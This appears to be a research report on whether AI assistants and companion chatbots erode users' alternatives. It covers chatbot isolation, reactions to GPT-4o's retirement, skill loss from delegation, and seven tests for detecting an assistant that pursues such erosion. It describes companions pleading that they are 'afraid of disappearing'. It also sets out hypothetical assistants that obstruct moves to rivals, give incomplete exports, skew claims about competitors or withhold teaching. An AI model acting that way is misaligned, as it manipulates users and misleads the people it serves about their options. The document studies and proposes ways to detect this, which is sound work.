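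The study can't establish that companion chatbots caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only at the follow-up, so they don't know whether it had fallen. People who already had little company may have used chatbots more. A house move or a period of depression could also have reduced someone's social life and increased their chatbot use. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but this can't rule out either possibility.

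Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, largely because they had left the website that recruited them. The most intensive users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues used a standard statistical correction for the dropout, but it can't recover what the missing people would have answered.

There is independent evidence that lonely people choose companion chatbots. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which users with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship. These users had poor alternatives before they started using the chatbot, and it may even help them. The paper also cites experiments and observational studies that found reduced loneliness under some conditions, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to users feeling heard.

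Even if companion chatbots did cause people to spend less time with others, users' alternatives to the chatbot would start to get worse only when their friends stopped calling or they became less comfortable around people. To measure this, researchers would have to ask whether users still had someone to turn to.

### Replacing GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the new model appeared in the same app, so users had no records to move and no new software to learn. For some of them, the difficulty of switching was almost entirely emotional. In the protest that followed, Lai found more posts about attachment to GPT-4o than about dependence on it for work. The protest led OpenAI to restore the model within days.

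Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied people who had relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. They analysed about 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. The community's mood had been slowly improving, but it began to decline after GPT-5 arrived. Participants described companions that seemed censored or "lobotomized". A few preferred the new model, including one who was glad their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

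Do and colleagues found similar distress among users of AI companions other than GPT-4o. They compiled 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions, including shutdowns, new limits and the removal of features, and examined Reddit communities before and after 19 of them. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change took away something the relationship depended on. The researchers used automated classifiers to measure distress from the wording of posts, so the results describe the communities' language, not clinical diagnoses.

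How much replacing a model hurts users depends partly on how the company handles it. In 22 of the 30 cases, the company offered users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or keep using the old model for a while. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss.

Attachment, much like the assistant's memory of the joinery's habits, makes staying more valuable and leaving harder. The grief over GPT-4o shows that leaving can be very hard. It doesn't show that GPT-4o did anything to make leaving harder, since people also grieve for things that were simply good, and it doesn't show that anyone's human relationships had got worse.

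The attachment also made GPT-4o harder for OpenAI to replace, because retiring the model, whatever its faults, would upset people who relied on it. This protected the model only to a limited extent, since OpenAI announced its retirement five months later.

### Companions that encouraged a move

Some users responded to the change by copying their companions' saved memories and instructions from ChatGPT into Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer. Many of the people Lee and colleagues studied said their companion had encouraged the move. Some companions had also asked users to keep written records of the relationship, or had written them themselves, which made moving easier.

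Accounts of ChatGPT helping users leave for a competitor don't fit well with the theory that it had learned to keep people by any means. A score based on visits to ChatGPT would penalise a model for giving such help. If these accounts are typical, either the score had little influence on such conversations or the model's tendency to go along with the user was stronger.

Some companions expressed panic in their encouragement, and one said it was "afraid of disappearing". Lee and colleagues suggest that this probably motivated people to act. Such a plea makes it easier to move to another company but harder to give up the companion altogether. It therefore improves the alternatives for someone choosing between ChatGPT and Grok, but may worsen them for someone choosing between the companion and other people. The same message can count as erosion or its opposite, depending on which alternative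 the investigator is examining.

The interviews also suggest that companions and people do not always compete for the same place in someone's life. Five of the 13 interviewees had human partners, and some said the companion helped them be more sociable or more patient at home. One interviewee's husband had asked for the AI relationship to end, while another's wife was happy with it. The interviewees had joined communities for AI relationships and agreed to talk about them, so people who had been hurt and left are probably missing.

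### What would link isolation to retention

No study has yet shown that a model learned to isolate people because isolation kept them coming back. Knox and colleagues list training for engagement as one possible cause of harmful traits in companion chatbots, and note that the makers of one such chatbot, XiaoIce, explicitly optimised it for engagement. But they list other possible causes, such as training data that already contains the trait, and present all the links as hypotheses for others to test.

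Nobody has measured whether isolating users from friends and family keeps them using a companion chatbot for longer. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's replies but recorded only what users did in the next few minutes. Zhang and colleagues followed people for a year but didn't record what their companions told them about friends and family. A company could match users whose companion had discouraged them from seeing a friend or relative to similar users whose companion hadn't, and check who was still active months later. It would have to account for circumstances such as a family quarrel, which makes a user more likely both to hear such advice and to want someone to talk to.

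Even if isolating users did raise retention, researchers would still need to show that training had taught chatbots to do it. OpenAI chose at least one version of GPT-4o partly because users returned to it more often, but nobody has published a comparison of how often that version and the rejected ones gave isolating replies. Such a comparison could show whether the selection favoured isolation. Better evidence would come from training two copies of a companion on the same conversations, rewarding only one for return visits, and comparing their replies when a user mentions a friend's invitation to dinner.

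## Measuring the loss of the user's own skill

An assistant that does someone's work competes partly with that person's own ability to do it, much as a companion chatbot competes with a user's friends. This ability is often the last alternative left, because it doesn't depend on another supplier. An office manager who can keep accounts on a spreadsheet can still do so if a rival product shuts down or a freelancer retires.

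In the original invented figures, the office manager's bookkeeping is worth £400 a month to the joinery, less than the rival product or the freelancer. If neither of those is available, the joinery falls back on the manager, and the assistant's margin is £500. If the manager has also forgotten how to do the books, the joinery falls back on the box of receipts, worth £100, and the margin is £800.

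Fallback performance, which is how well the user does the task without the system, measures the user's own skill directly. Performance with the system is a poor substitute. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked first with an AI and then alone. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31, 97 participants).

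A tester could give the office manager a month of invoices from an invented firm to see whether the manager can still keep books. A second test on the joinery's own ledgers would also pick up the effect of private filing codes. Both results need a baseline, such as the manager's score before the joinery adopted the assistant or the scores of similar managers who never had one. The tester should also allow time for relearning. If a week's practice restores the skill, the switching cost is only a week of the manager's time.

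### How delegation can feed on itself

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and hands the rest to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. They change over time as follows:

change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

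Here θ_a is the AI's skill, Δ is how strongly disuse reduces skill, and κ is how quickly the person's habits change. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the gain from practice, which is largest for someone who does most tasks alone and has a lot to learn. The loss from disuse, Δpθ, is largest for someone who delegates often and has a lot of skill to lose. In the second equation, which compares the person's errors with the AI's, delegation grows while the AI is better and shrinks while it is worse.

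Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2. If the person's skill is also 0.5 and they delegate a third of their tasks, their skill and their rate of delegation both stay the same. Practice adds ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ to their skill, and disuse removes 2 × ⅓ × ½ = ⅓. They have no reason to delegate more or less because the AI is as skilled as they are.

This balance is unstable. If the same person delegates 40% of tasks, practice adds 0.3 and disuse removes 0.4. Their skill falls below the AI's, so they delegate more and practise less, until they have no skill left. If they delegate 25%, practice adds 0.375 and disuse removes 0.25. Their skill rises above the AI's, and they gradually stop using it.

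A boundary rises from no skill and no delegation, through the balance point, to full skill and full delegation. People who start above it end with no skill, and people who start below it end with full skill. The more skill people have, the more they can delegate before they cross it. The table gives examples with κ = 3, Huang and Vishnoi's default.

| AI's skill | Person's starting skill | Share delegated at the start | Where the person ends |
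|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | Full skill |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | No skill |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | Full skill |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% | No skill, after first improving to about 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 25% | No skill |

The fourth person gets better before getting worse, so an early test of fallback performance would look reassuring.

The first and last people differ only in the AI they use. With an AI of skill 0.8, the balance point moves to skill 0.8 and delegation of one ninth. The person has to improve much further before working alone looks as good as delegating, and they keep delegating more in the meantime. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI moves the boundary down, which enlarges the region that ends in skill loss. For anyone who starts between the extremes, a good enough AI puts them in that region.

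Delegating a fixed share of tasks is less dangerous. Someone who always delegates 30% of tasks settles at a skill of 0.54 when Δ is 2, however good the AI is. Skill collapses only when people delegate more as the AI outperforms them.

Under the model's assumptions, everyone who never uses AI eventually becomes perfect, and everyone who delegates everything ends up with no skill. A real office manager would probably level off at competent bookkeeping without AI, and would still remember basics such as what an invoice is after delegating everything. When Huang and Vishnoi let people in the model learn from the AI's answers, they could still end up with low skill and heavy delegation, but no longer with zero skill. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe a pattern and haven't fitted it to real people. Fitting it would require recording what people delegate and having them do occasional,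 randomly chosen tasks alone.

### Skills people don't build

The model combines the claims that delegation deprives people of practice and that it weakens skills they already have. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with American adults recruited online. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, 667 people solved three easy problems alone. They then did 11 more, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give the answer if asked, and the rest without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three final problems. The AI group solved 71% of them and the control group 77%.

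An earlier version found a larger gap, 57% against 74%. But it excluded people who had solved too few problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems in that version, 20% against 11%. In the better controlled experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them do worse.

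In the better controlled experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the groups seem to have differed in other ways, since people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group.

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget fractions. The AI group more likely missed practice that the control group got, or was disrupted by losing access to the chatbot.

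The clearest result for students comes from a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Yao (2026) summarises in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised grades by 48% on practice problems but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the drop in exam grades.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave a GPT-4o-based assistant to a random half of 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar Python library. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors. The AI group didn't finish the coding significantly faster. Within that group, subgroups that asked for explanations or conceptual help averaged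 65–86% on the quiz, while those that handed over the coding or debugging averaged 24–39%. These subgroups were small and not randomly assigned.

An agent that edits files directly leaves even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game with either such an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group built better games faster but did much worse on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent built games as good as the experts' but understood them less well, so the two groups could not be told apart by their games alone.

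All the students then had to extend their game using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version. Starting with better code seems to have roughly made up for understanding it less. The students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well.

Results over longer periods are mixed. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly. Among people who had reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice shifted more towards this pattern scored higher, though that result was borderline. The contest's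 qualifying rounds may have filtered out people who had let AI do their practice for them.

### Skills people already had

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared procedures performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after it.

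The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Science Media Centre (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may simply have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

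A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
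|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the result for the experienced doctors is statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning over these two years, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, and in Huang and Vishnoi's model, such people have no reason to start relying on it.

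In one trial, experienced lawyers even improved. Autor and colleagues randomly gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, raters would mark the work without knowing who had used AI. The newsletter The Signal reports that in a final task without AI, lawyers who had been given it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and that the gap among senior lawyers was 0.45. Yao adds that junior lawyers showed no average gain, and that more of them did well than in the control group but more also did badly.

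Daniel Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that law students in his study who used AI early in a series of tasks also did better later without it. But Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group used AI too, as a final editor.

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens to a bookkeeper who stops doing the books for five years. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) calls for long-term studies of experienced programmers for the same reason. So far, people learning a task seem to have more to lose than people who already know it. The joinery's current office manager may therefore be fine, but a successor who starts out with the assistant may never learn to reconcile a bank account.

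### Why skill loss is usually a by-product

Huang and Vishnoi's equations don't include the AI's score or its maker's revenue. In their model, people delegate because the AI does better work today, and their skill fades because they don't use it. Huang and Vishnoi write that the loss does not come "from an explicit incentive misalignment". An honest assistant scored only on task accuracy could leave the office manager as helpless as an assistant scored on renewals would.

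Skill loss is therefore by-product erosion by default, even though it can be a commercial advantage. It becomes pursued erosion if the system speeds it up because doing so raises the score. A system could do this by withholding explanations, by discouraging practice, for example by telling the office manager that checking the bank account by hand is a waste of time, or by exaggerating its own ability. Huang and Vishnoi found that people who overestimate the AI are more likely to end up with low skill, because they delegate more.

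Bastani and colleagues compared two versions of ChatGPT and found that the form of the help matters. A company might test both, find that students return more often to the one that gives answers, and release it for that reason. The lost exam marks would be a result of that selection if students returned because they hadn't learned to manage alone, but only a by-product if they returned because answers are convenient. None of these experiments changed what the AI was rewarded for, so none can show that a system pursued the loss of skill.

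### When temptation changes the choice

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how an extra option can make a person worse off when resisting temptation takes effort. Standard economic models rule this out because a person can ignore the option, so an economist might ask why anyone should worry about a loss of skill that people choose for themselves.

They model a junior researcher who can choose a project that pays off now or a better one that pays off later. Working without AI can build skill, while using it doesn't. The value of a choice in each period is

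u = r − α(τ − r)² + future payoff

where r is what the choice pays now, τ is the most that any available choice would pay now, and α is how hard the researcher finds it to resist. The future payoff is already discounted for the wait.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. Success is worth 1 on the quick project and 1.5 on the slow one, and α is 0.5. Before AI arrives, the slow project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.52 and the quick one is worth 0.4, so the researcher picks the slow one.

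Once AI is available, the tempting payoff rises to 0.8. Working alone on the slow project is now worth 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.28, and working alone on the quick one is worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.32. A researcher who cares enough about the future to keep refusing AI will therefore switch to the quick project and be worse off than before, without ever using the AI. Other researchers give in and either let the AI do the slow project, learning nothing from it, or switch to the quick project and let the AI do that.

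AI can also encourage learning in this model. Skilled people face more temptation because they could earn more right now, so some researchers stay unskilled to avoid it. AI exposes unskilled researchers to temptation too, which removes this reason to stay unskilled.

Fudenberg and Levine's model is highly stylised, and they don't estimate how common each outcome is. But it explains why the coding agent wasn't necessarily good for the students in Balepur and colleagues' study, even though they preferred it. The model also has no supplier who charges for the AI, so it leaves out a further risk of depending on one.

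### When giving up a skill makes sense

Most people can no longer do long division quickly, and few miss it. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software freed professionals from raw calculation to look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence of deskilling as thin and contrasts it with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Requiring the office manager to maintain a skill nobody needs would waste the joinery's money.

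But chess players still had to play tournament games without the computer, and a calculator is cheap, reliable and available from dozens of makers. Yao argues that routine skill loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. A skill is worth keeping when the expected harm from lacking it outweighs the time and effort of maintaining it. This can happen if the supplier can raise its prices, the system can fail, or somebody has to check the system's work.

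Price is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose keeping the office manager in practice costs the joinery £40 a month. The manager's skill holds down the assistant's fee only if the rival and the freelancer both disappear. The joinery would then pay up to £600 a month before going back to the manager's spreadsheet, or up to £900 if the skill were gone and the only alternative were the box of receipts. The skill would therefore save at most £300 a month, so on price alone it is worth keeping only if the chance of losing both the rival and the freelancer is above about 13%. With several good suppliers, letting the skill go may well be the right decision.

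An outage matters more when the work can't wait. Losing the tool for a day in March would hardly affect the joinery, but losing it on the day the tax return is due could lead to a penalty. People who lose the tool aren't always worse off than before they had it. Yao cites a call-centre study in which workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it.

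The comparison with calculators is weakest when it comes to checking. People rarely need to check a calculator's sums, but an AI assistant can file an invoice wrongly and give a confident reason for it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI degrades the abilities people need to oversee it. They trace the problem to Bainbridge's (1983) "irony of automation", in which operators of a highly automated system get so little practice that they are least prepared when they have to step in. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the skill that suffered most was debugging, which developers would need to catch an AI's mistakes.

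Checking a ledger takes less skill than keeping one, and the joinery can pay someone outside to do some of the checking. Its accountant already looks at the books every spring. But if the assistant starts misfiling a supplier's invoices in April and the office manager can no longer spot the mistake, nobody will notice until the accountant's next check, most of a year later.

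## Behavioural signatures of outside-option erosion

An owner who finds that the office manager can no longer check a ledger knows that a fallback has weakened, but not whether the AI assistant's training contributed. Seven patterns in the assistant's conduct and its effects could help an investigator find out. The list combines evidence from economics and from tests of AI systems, but it is not an established instrument. Nobody has checked how often it would detect erosion that a system pursued, or how often it would wrongly flag a system that had not pursued any.

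| | Signature | Data it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renewals rise and fallback performance falls while the quality of assisted work stays flat | Renewal records, tests without the assistant, blind marking of ledgers | Erosion, but not its cause |
| 2 | Conduct changes when a rival or an exit comes up | Paired requests that differ in one detail | Suggests pursuit |
| 3 | Errors about alternatives lean one way, and errors elsewhere don't | Checked claims about rivals and about unrelated products | Suggests pursuit |
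| 4 | Work is harder to hand over than the task requires | Trial handovers to several successors | Suggests pursuit |
| 5 | The assistant withholds help only where it would make the user independent | Paired requests to do a task and to teach it | Suggests pursuit |
| 6 | Obstruction grows as the alternative improves | The same request with rivals of different quality | Suggests pursuit |
| 7 | The conduct fades when the score no longer depends on the alternative | Versions of the assistant, or of its situation, that differ only in what raises the score | The strongest evidence of pursuit |

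The ranking depends on how often an innocent assistant would show each pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one assistant in ten pursues erosion. Of those, 60% leave ledgers that are hard to take over, but so do 40% of the others. Finding such a ledger raises the chance that an assistant is pursuing erosion only from 10% to 14%. Suppose also that 80% of the pursuing assistants drop their private codes when the score stops depending on renewal, and only 5% of the others do. Seeing this raises the chance from 10% to 64%.

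Among the patterns that suggest a system is pursuing the erosion of outside options, a difficult handover is the weakest evidence, because untidy work is common. Obstruction that increases with the rival's quality is probably the strongest, because it has few innocent explanations. An investigator also shouldn't count one fault as two pieces of evidence. For example, an assistant that keeps poor records will both fail a handover test and give a poor export to an owner who wants to leave.

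### Renewals rise while fallback performance falls

Suppose that over two years the share of firms renewing the assistant rises from 80% to 90%, while office managers' scores on a month of practice books kept without it fall from 85 to 60 out of 100. Suppose also that an accountant who marks the assisted ledgers without knowing their dates finds no change in quality. The managers have then become a weaker fallback, and better bookkeeping doesn't explain why more firms renew.

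Renewal rates may also have risen because the fee fell or the assistant became faster, so the investigator has to check those too. They also rise as unhappy customers leave. If half of a group of new firms renew 95% of the time and the other half 60%, the group's renewal rate is 78% in the first year, 81% in the second and 85% in the third, even though no firm has become more likely to renew. To control for this, the investigator can compare firms that have had the assistant for the same length of time.

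The test also has to cover the customer's best alternative. For the joinery, the office manager's spreadsheet is a worse option than the rival or the freelancer, so its decline can't be why the joinery renews. A more informative test would be to give the joinery's ledgers to the rival once a year and grade the results.

Heavy use alone is not a sign of erosion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI, doesn't count a preference for AI as dependency when other resources "remain available and functional". For example, a firm that gives an AI assistant every invoice still has a fallback if it could do its own books tomorrow.

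Ordinary disuse could still explain the managers' lower scores. To find out whether the renewal score also lowered them, the investigator would need to study firms using an assistant that the maker had scored only on accuracy.

### Conduct changes when a rival comes up

An investigator can test for outside-option erosion by giving the assistant the same request with two different reasons. For example, a business owner asks it to export last year's ledger, in one version to make a backup and in the other to try a rival product. If only the second export has missing fields, or arrives after three messages about the risks of moving, the mention of the rival has changed the assistant's conduct. The investigator needs many such pairs, because a model's answers vary even when the request stays the same.

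An honest assistant might also treat the two requests differently, because moving to another product takes more information than a backup does, and the rival may be unable to import the rules for awkward suppliers. This explanation can be tested with two more requests, one to send the ledger to an accountant who uses different software and one to move the joinery to the maker's own newer product. Both require a transfer, but neither threatens the maker's income. If the assistant helps fully with both and gives a poor export only when the joinery is moving to the rival, the difficulty of the transfer can't be the reason.

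Companion chatbots that plead with departing users come closest to a documented case of outside-option erosion. An incomplete data export to a competing product is harder to spot than a plea. Kran and colleagues measured what they call user retention and found it in 77% of answers on average, but their measure records whether a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship. A bookkeeping assistant could make no such attempt and still leave half the ledger out of an export to a competitor.

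### Errors about alternatives lean one way

Every assistant makes mistakes about other products. Suppose an investigator checks an assistant's claims about rivals and finds 20 errors, 17 of which make a rival look worse. If errors were equally likely to make a rival look better or worse, 17 or more of the 20 would make a rival look worse in about one in 780 such checks.

Outdated information should produce errors both for and against a rival product. Software tends to gain features, so an assistant with old information will often deny that the rival has a feature it has since added. Prices usually rise, so the assistant will also tend to quote a price that is too low. If it understates the rival's features but overstates its price, old information is a poor explanation.

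The investigator can also ask the assistant about products in which its maker has no stake, such as software for planning timber cuts. Errors caused by old information should follow the same pattern for these products, and giving the assistant the rival's current manual should remove most of the errors.

Catal and colleagues tested models that write code, and listed documented alternatives from several providers in some of the prompts. This did not consistently reduce the models' bias towards their own makers' services, so ignorance of the alternatives is unlikely to fully explain the bias. The researchers warn against reading their results as evidence of intent, because they measured what the models chose and not why.

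### Work that is hard to hand over

The most direct way to test a handover is to interrupt the work and give it to someone else. KC and Budathoki (2026) did this in *Handoff Debt* with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and test software by themselves. They interrupted an agent's work on 75 programming tasks at a total of 181 points, and had each of three models take over. The successor received only the files in some runs, and in others also received a full record of what the first agent had done or notes based on that record.

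With the record or notes, the successors' median step count fell by 20–59%. They also solved more tasks, but that gain was smaller and varied between models. The files alone were least adequate when the first agent had just failed a test and begun to fix the problem, because the successor couldn't see what had failed or why the code had changed.

The joinery could run the same test by stopping the assistant in the middle of March and giving copies of the books to the rival and several freelance bookkeepers. They would finish the month, some from the ledger alone and some with whatever notes the assistant leaves. The investigator would also want an accountant to keep and hand over a separate set of books for the same weeks, to judge whether the assistant's work is harder to take over than it needs to be.

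How well a handoff goes depends partly on who takes over. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same unfinished work across 1,039 tasks. Five of the six continued better from an organised record than from the last part of the transcript, but the record lowered the average score of the sixth, Kimi K2. The benchmark compares the models that receive the work, whereas judging the joinery's assistant would mean keeping the successors the same and changing who did the work before them.

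Poor notes and untidy work are common even where there is no customer to retain. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looks at coding agents that get stuck and hand a problem to a person. The agents reliably report what broke but often leave out what they have already fixed or checked.

A similar pattern appears in software maintenance. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou et al., 2026) compared agents extending human code with agents extending agent code that did the same job. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agents solved a smaller share of tasks when they started from agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity generally didn't explain the difference. The clearest clues were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which a reviewer looking for messy code could easily miss.

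In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own changes. The researchers trace most of this gap to plain mistakes. Two-thirds of the programs that agents inherited from themselves already failed earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared when the inherited program passed those tests and the next task wasn't already done.

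The two studies disagree about working code, possibly because they used different models and tasks. Patel and colleagues found a gap even though the agents' code had passed the existing tests. In practice, the joinery should correct the assistant's bookkeeping errors before the handover. If the rival then copes well, the problem was errors in the ledger, not that it was hard to follow.

In both studies the agents struggled with their own earlier work. A ledger that is as confusing to the assistant as to a rival makes the assistant less useful too, which gives customers less reason to stay. If private codes protect renewals, the assistant should be able to work from them easily while rivals can't. The investigator can look for that difference by timing the assistant and a rival on the same books.

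| Ledger (invented figures) | Hours for the assistant to finish the month | Hours for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, kept by an accountant | 1 | 1 |
| Untidy | 3 | 4 |
| Private codes | 1 | 4 |

Even the last row could have an innocent explanation. An assistant that remembers what its codes mean might develop shorthand, as people who work alone do. Asking it for a handover note can help test this. If the note explains the codes and the rival's time falls to about an hour, the codes were probably shorthand. If the assistant explains them to a temporary bookkeeper covering for the office manager but not to the rival, shorthand alone doesn't explain its behaviour.

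A ledger can also be hard to move because it depends on the AI maker's other services. When Catal and colleagues started three models off with one provider's service, the models mostly stayed with that provider in later files, even for unrelated tasks, so an early choice can spread. They stayed 20 to 28 percentage points more often when the provider was their own maker, though this may be because they know its services best.

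Nearly all this evidence concerns AI systems taking over work from other AI systems. The exception is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a program, with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended the result without AI. The second group took about as long, and produced code of similar quality, whether or not the first group had used AI. But the trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents could do whole tasks by themselves.

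A ledger also accumulates changes for years, and the findings on code with longer edit histories look less reassuring. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that leading models still have difficulty maintaining code quality as the code evolves. According to *SlopCodeBench* (2026), code that agents edit repeatedly often becomes wordier and more redundant. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), which sets out plans for a long-term study, says the lasting effects on maintainability are not well enough understood. None of these projects tests bookkeeping.

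### Help that stops short of teaching

An office manager sends an AI assistant the March bank statement and asks it to reconcile the account. A week later, the manager asks how to do it by hand. If the assistant did the reconciliation well but gives a vague, discouraging lesson, it has withheld help that would have made the manager less dependent on it.

An assistant that gives a poor lesson on reconciling an account by hand might just be bad at teaching. To check, the manager can ask for a lesson of similar difficulty that doesn't make it easier to stop using the assistant, such as how to build a custom report in it. If the assistant is bad at teaching, it will explain both badly. It is suspicious if the assistant gives a patient, thorough lesson on its own features but only two lines on reconciling the account. The investigator should also read the maker's instructions to the model, since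 a general order to keep answers short would affect both lessons.

The nearest existing measure is *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025). It tested 25 models on six behaviours that support people's ability to shape their own future, including asking clarifying questions and encouraging learning, with 500 messages from simulated users for each behaviour. In the learning test, a user asks for guidance on a problem but doesn't want to be told the answer. Another model marks the reply, starting from ten points and deducting, for example, seven for giving the answer away and four for asking no guiding questions.

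The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62.0%, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. Models typically explained the procedure step by step and then gave the answer, even though the user had asked them not to. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this may come from training that rewards correct answers, which would mean that the behaviour did not arise because it makes users more dependent on the model.

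A low score on this benchmark means the model helped too much. A user may learn little from an assistant that always gives the answer, but that assistant isn't withholding anything. The benchmark also has no paired requests, so it can't show whether a model teaches some subjects worse than others. And it uses single messages, while a manager losing a skill would ask for help over months.

### Obstruction that follows the rival's quality

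An assistant can obstruct a move to a rival product by exaggerating the risks, exporting data incompletely or delaying needlessly. Accurate criticism of a bad product doesn't count as obstruction. If the assistant obstructs moves because that keeps customers, how much it obstructs should depend on how tempting the rival is. An investigator can test this by keeping the owner's request the same and changing only the description of the rival, from a clumsy product to an excellent one.

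The investigator should measure obstruction per request. Counting complaints in ordinary transcripts would mislead, because owners ask more questions about leaving when a good rival appears. A better rival may also be newer or harder to move to, which would justify more warnings. Giving all the invented rivals the same import tools and track record rules out that explanation.

The incentive eventually stops growing. The table uses the earlier S-shaped curve, with a system worth 5 and no switching cost. The last column shows how quickly the chance of staying rises with the margin, in percentage points per unit.

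| Value of the rival | Margin | Chance of staying | Gain per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 2 points |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 10 points |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 25 points |
| 7 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 9 | −4 | 2% | 2 points |

An assistant gains most from obstructing a rival when the user's choice between them is close. It gains little from obstructing a bad rival, which the user would reject anyway, or one so good that the user will leave regardless. An investigator who tested only excellent rivals might see obstruction fall as they improved and wrongly conclude that the assistant was innocent.

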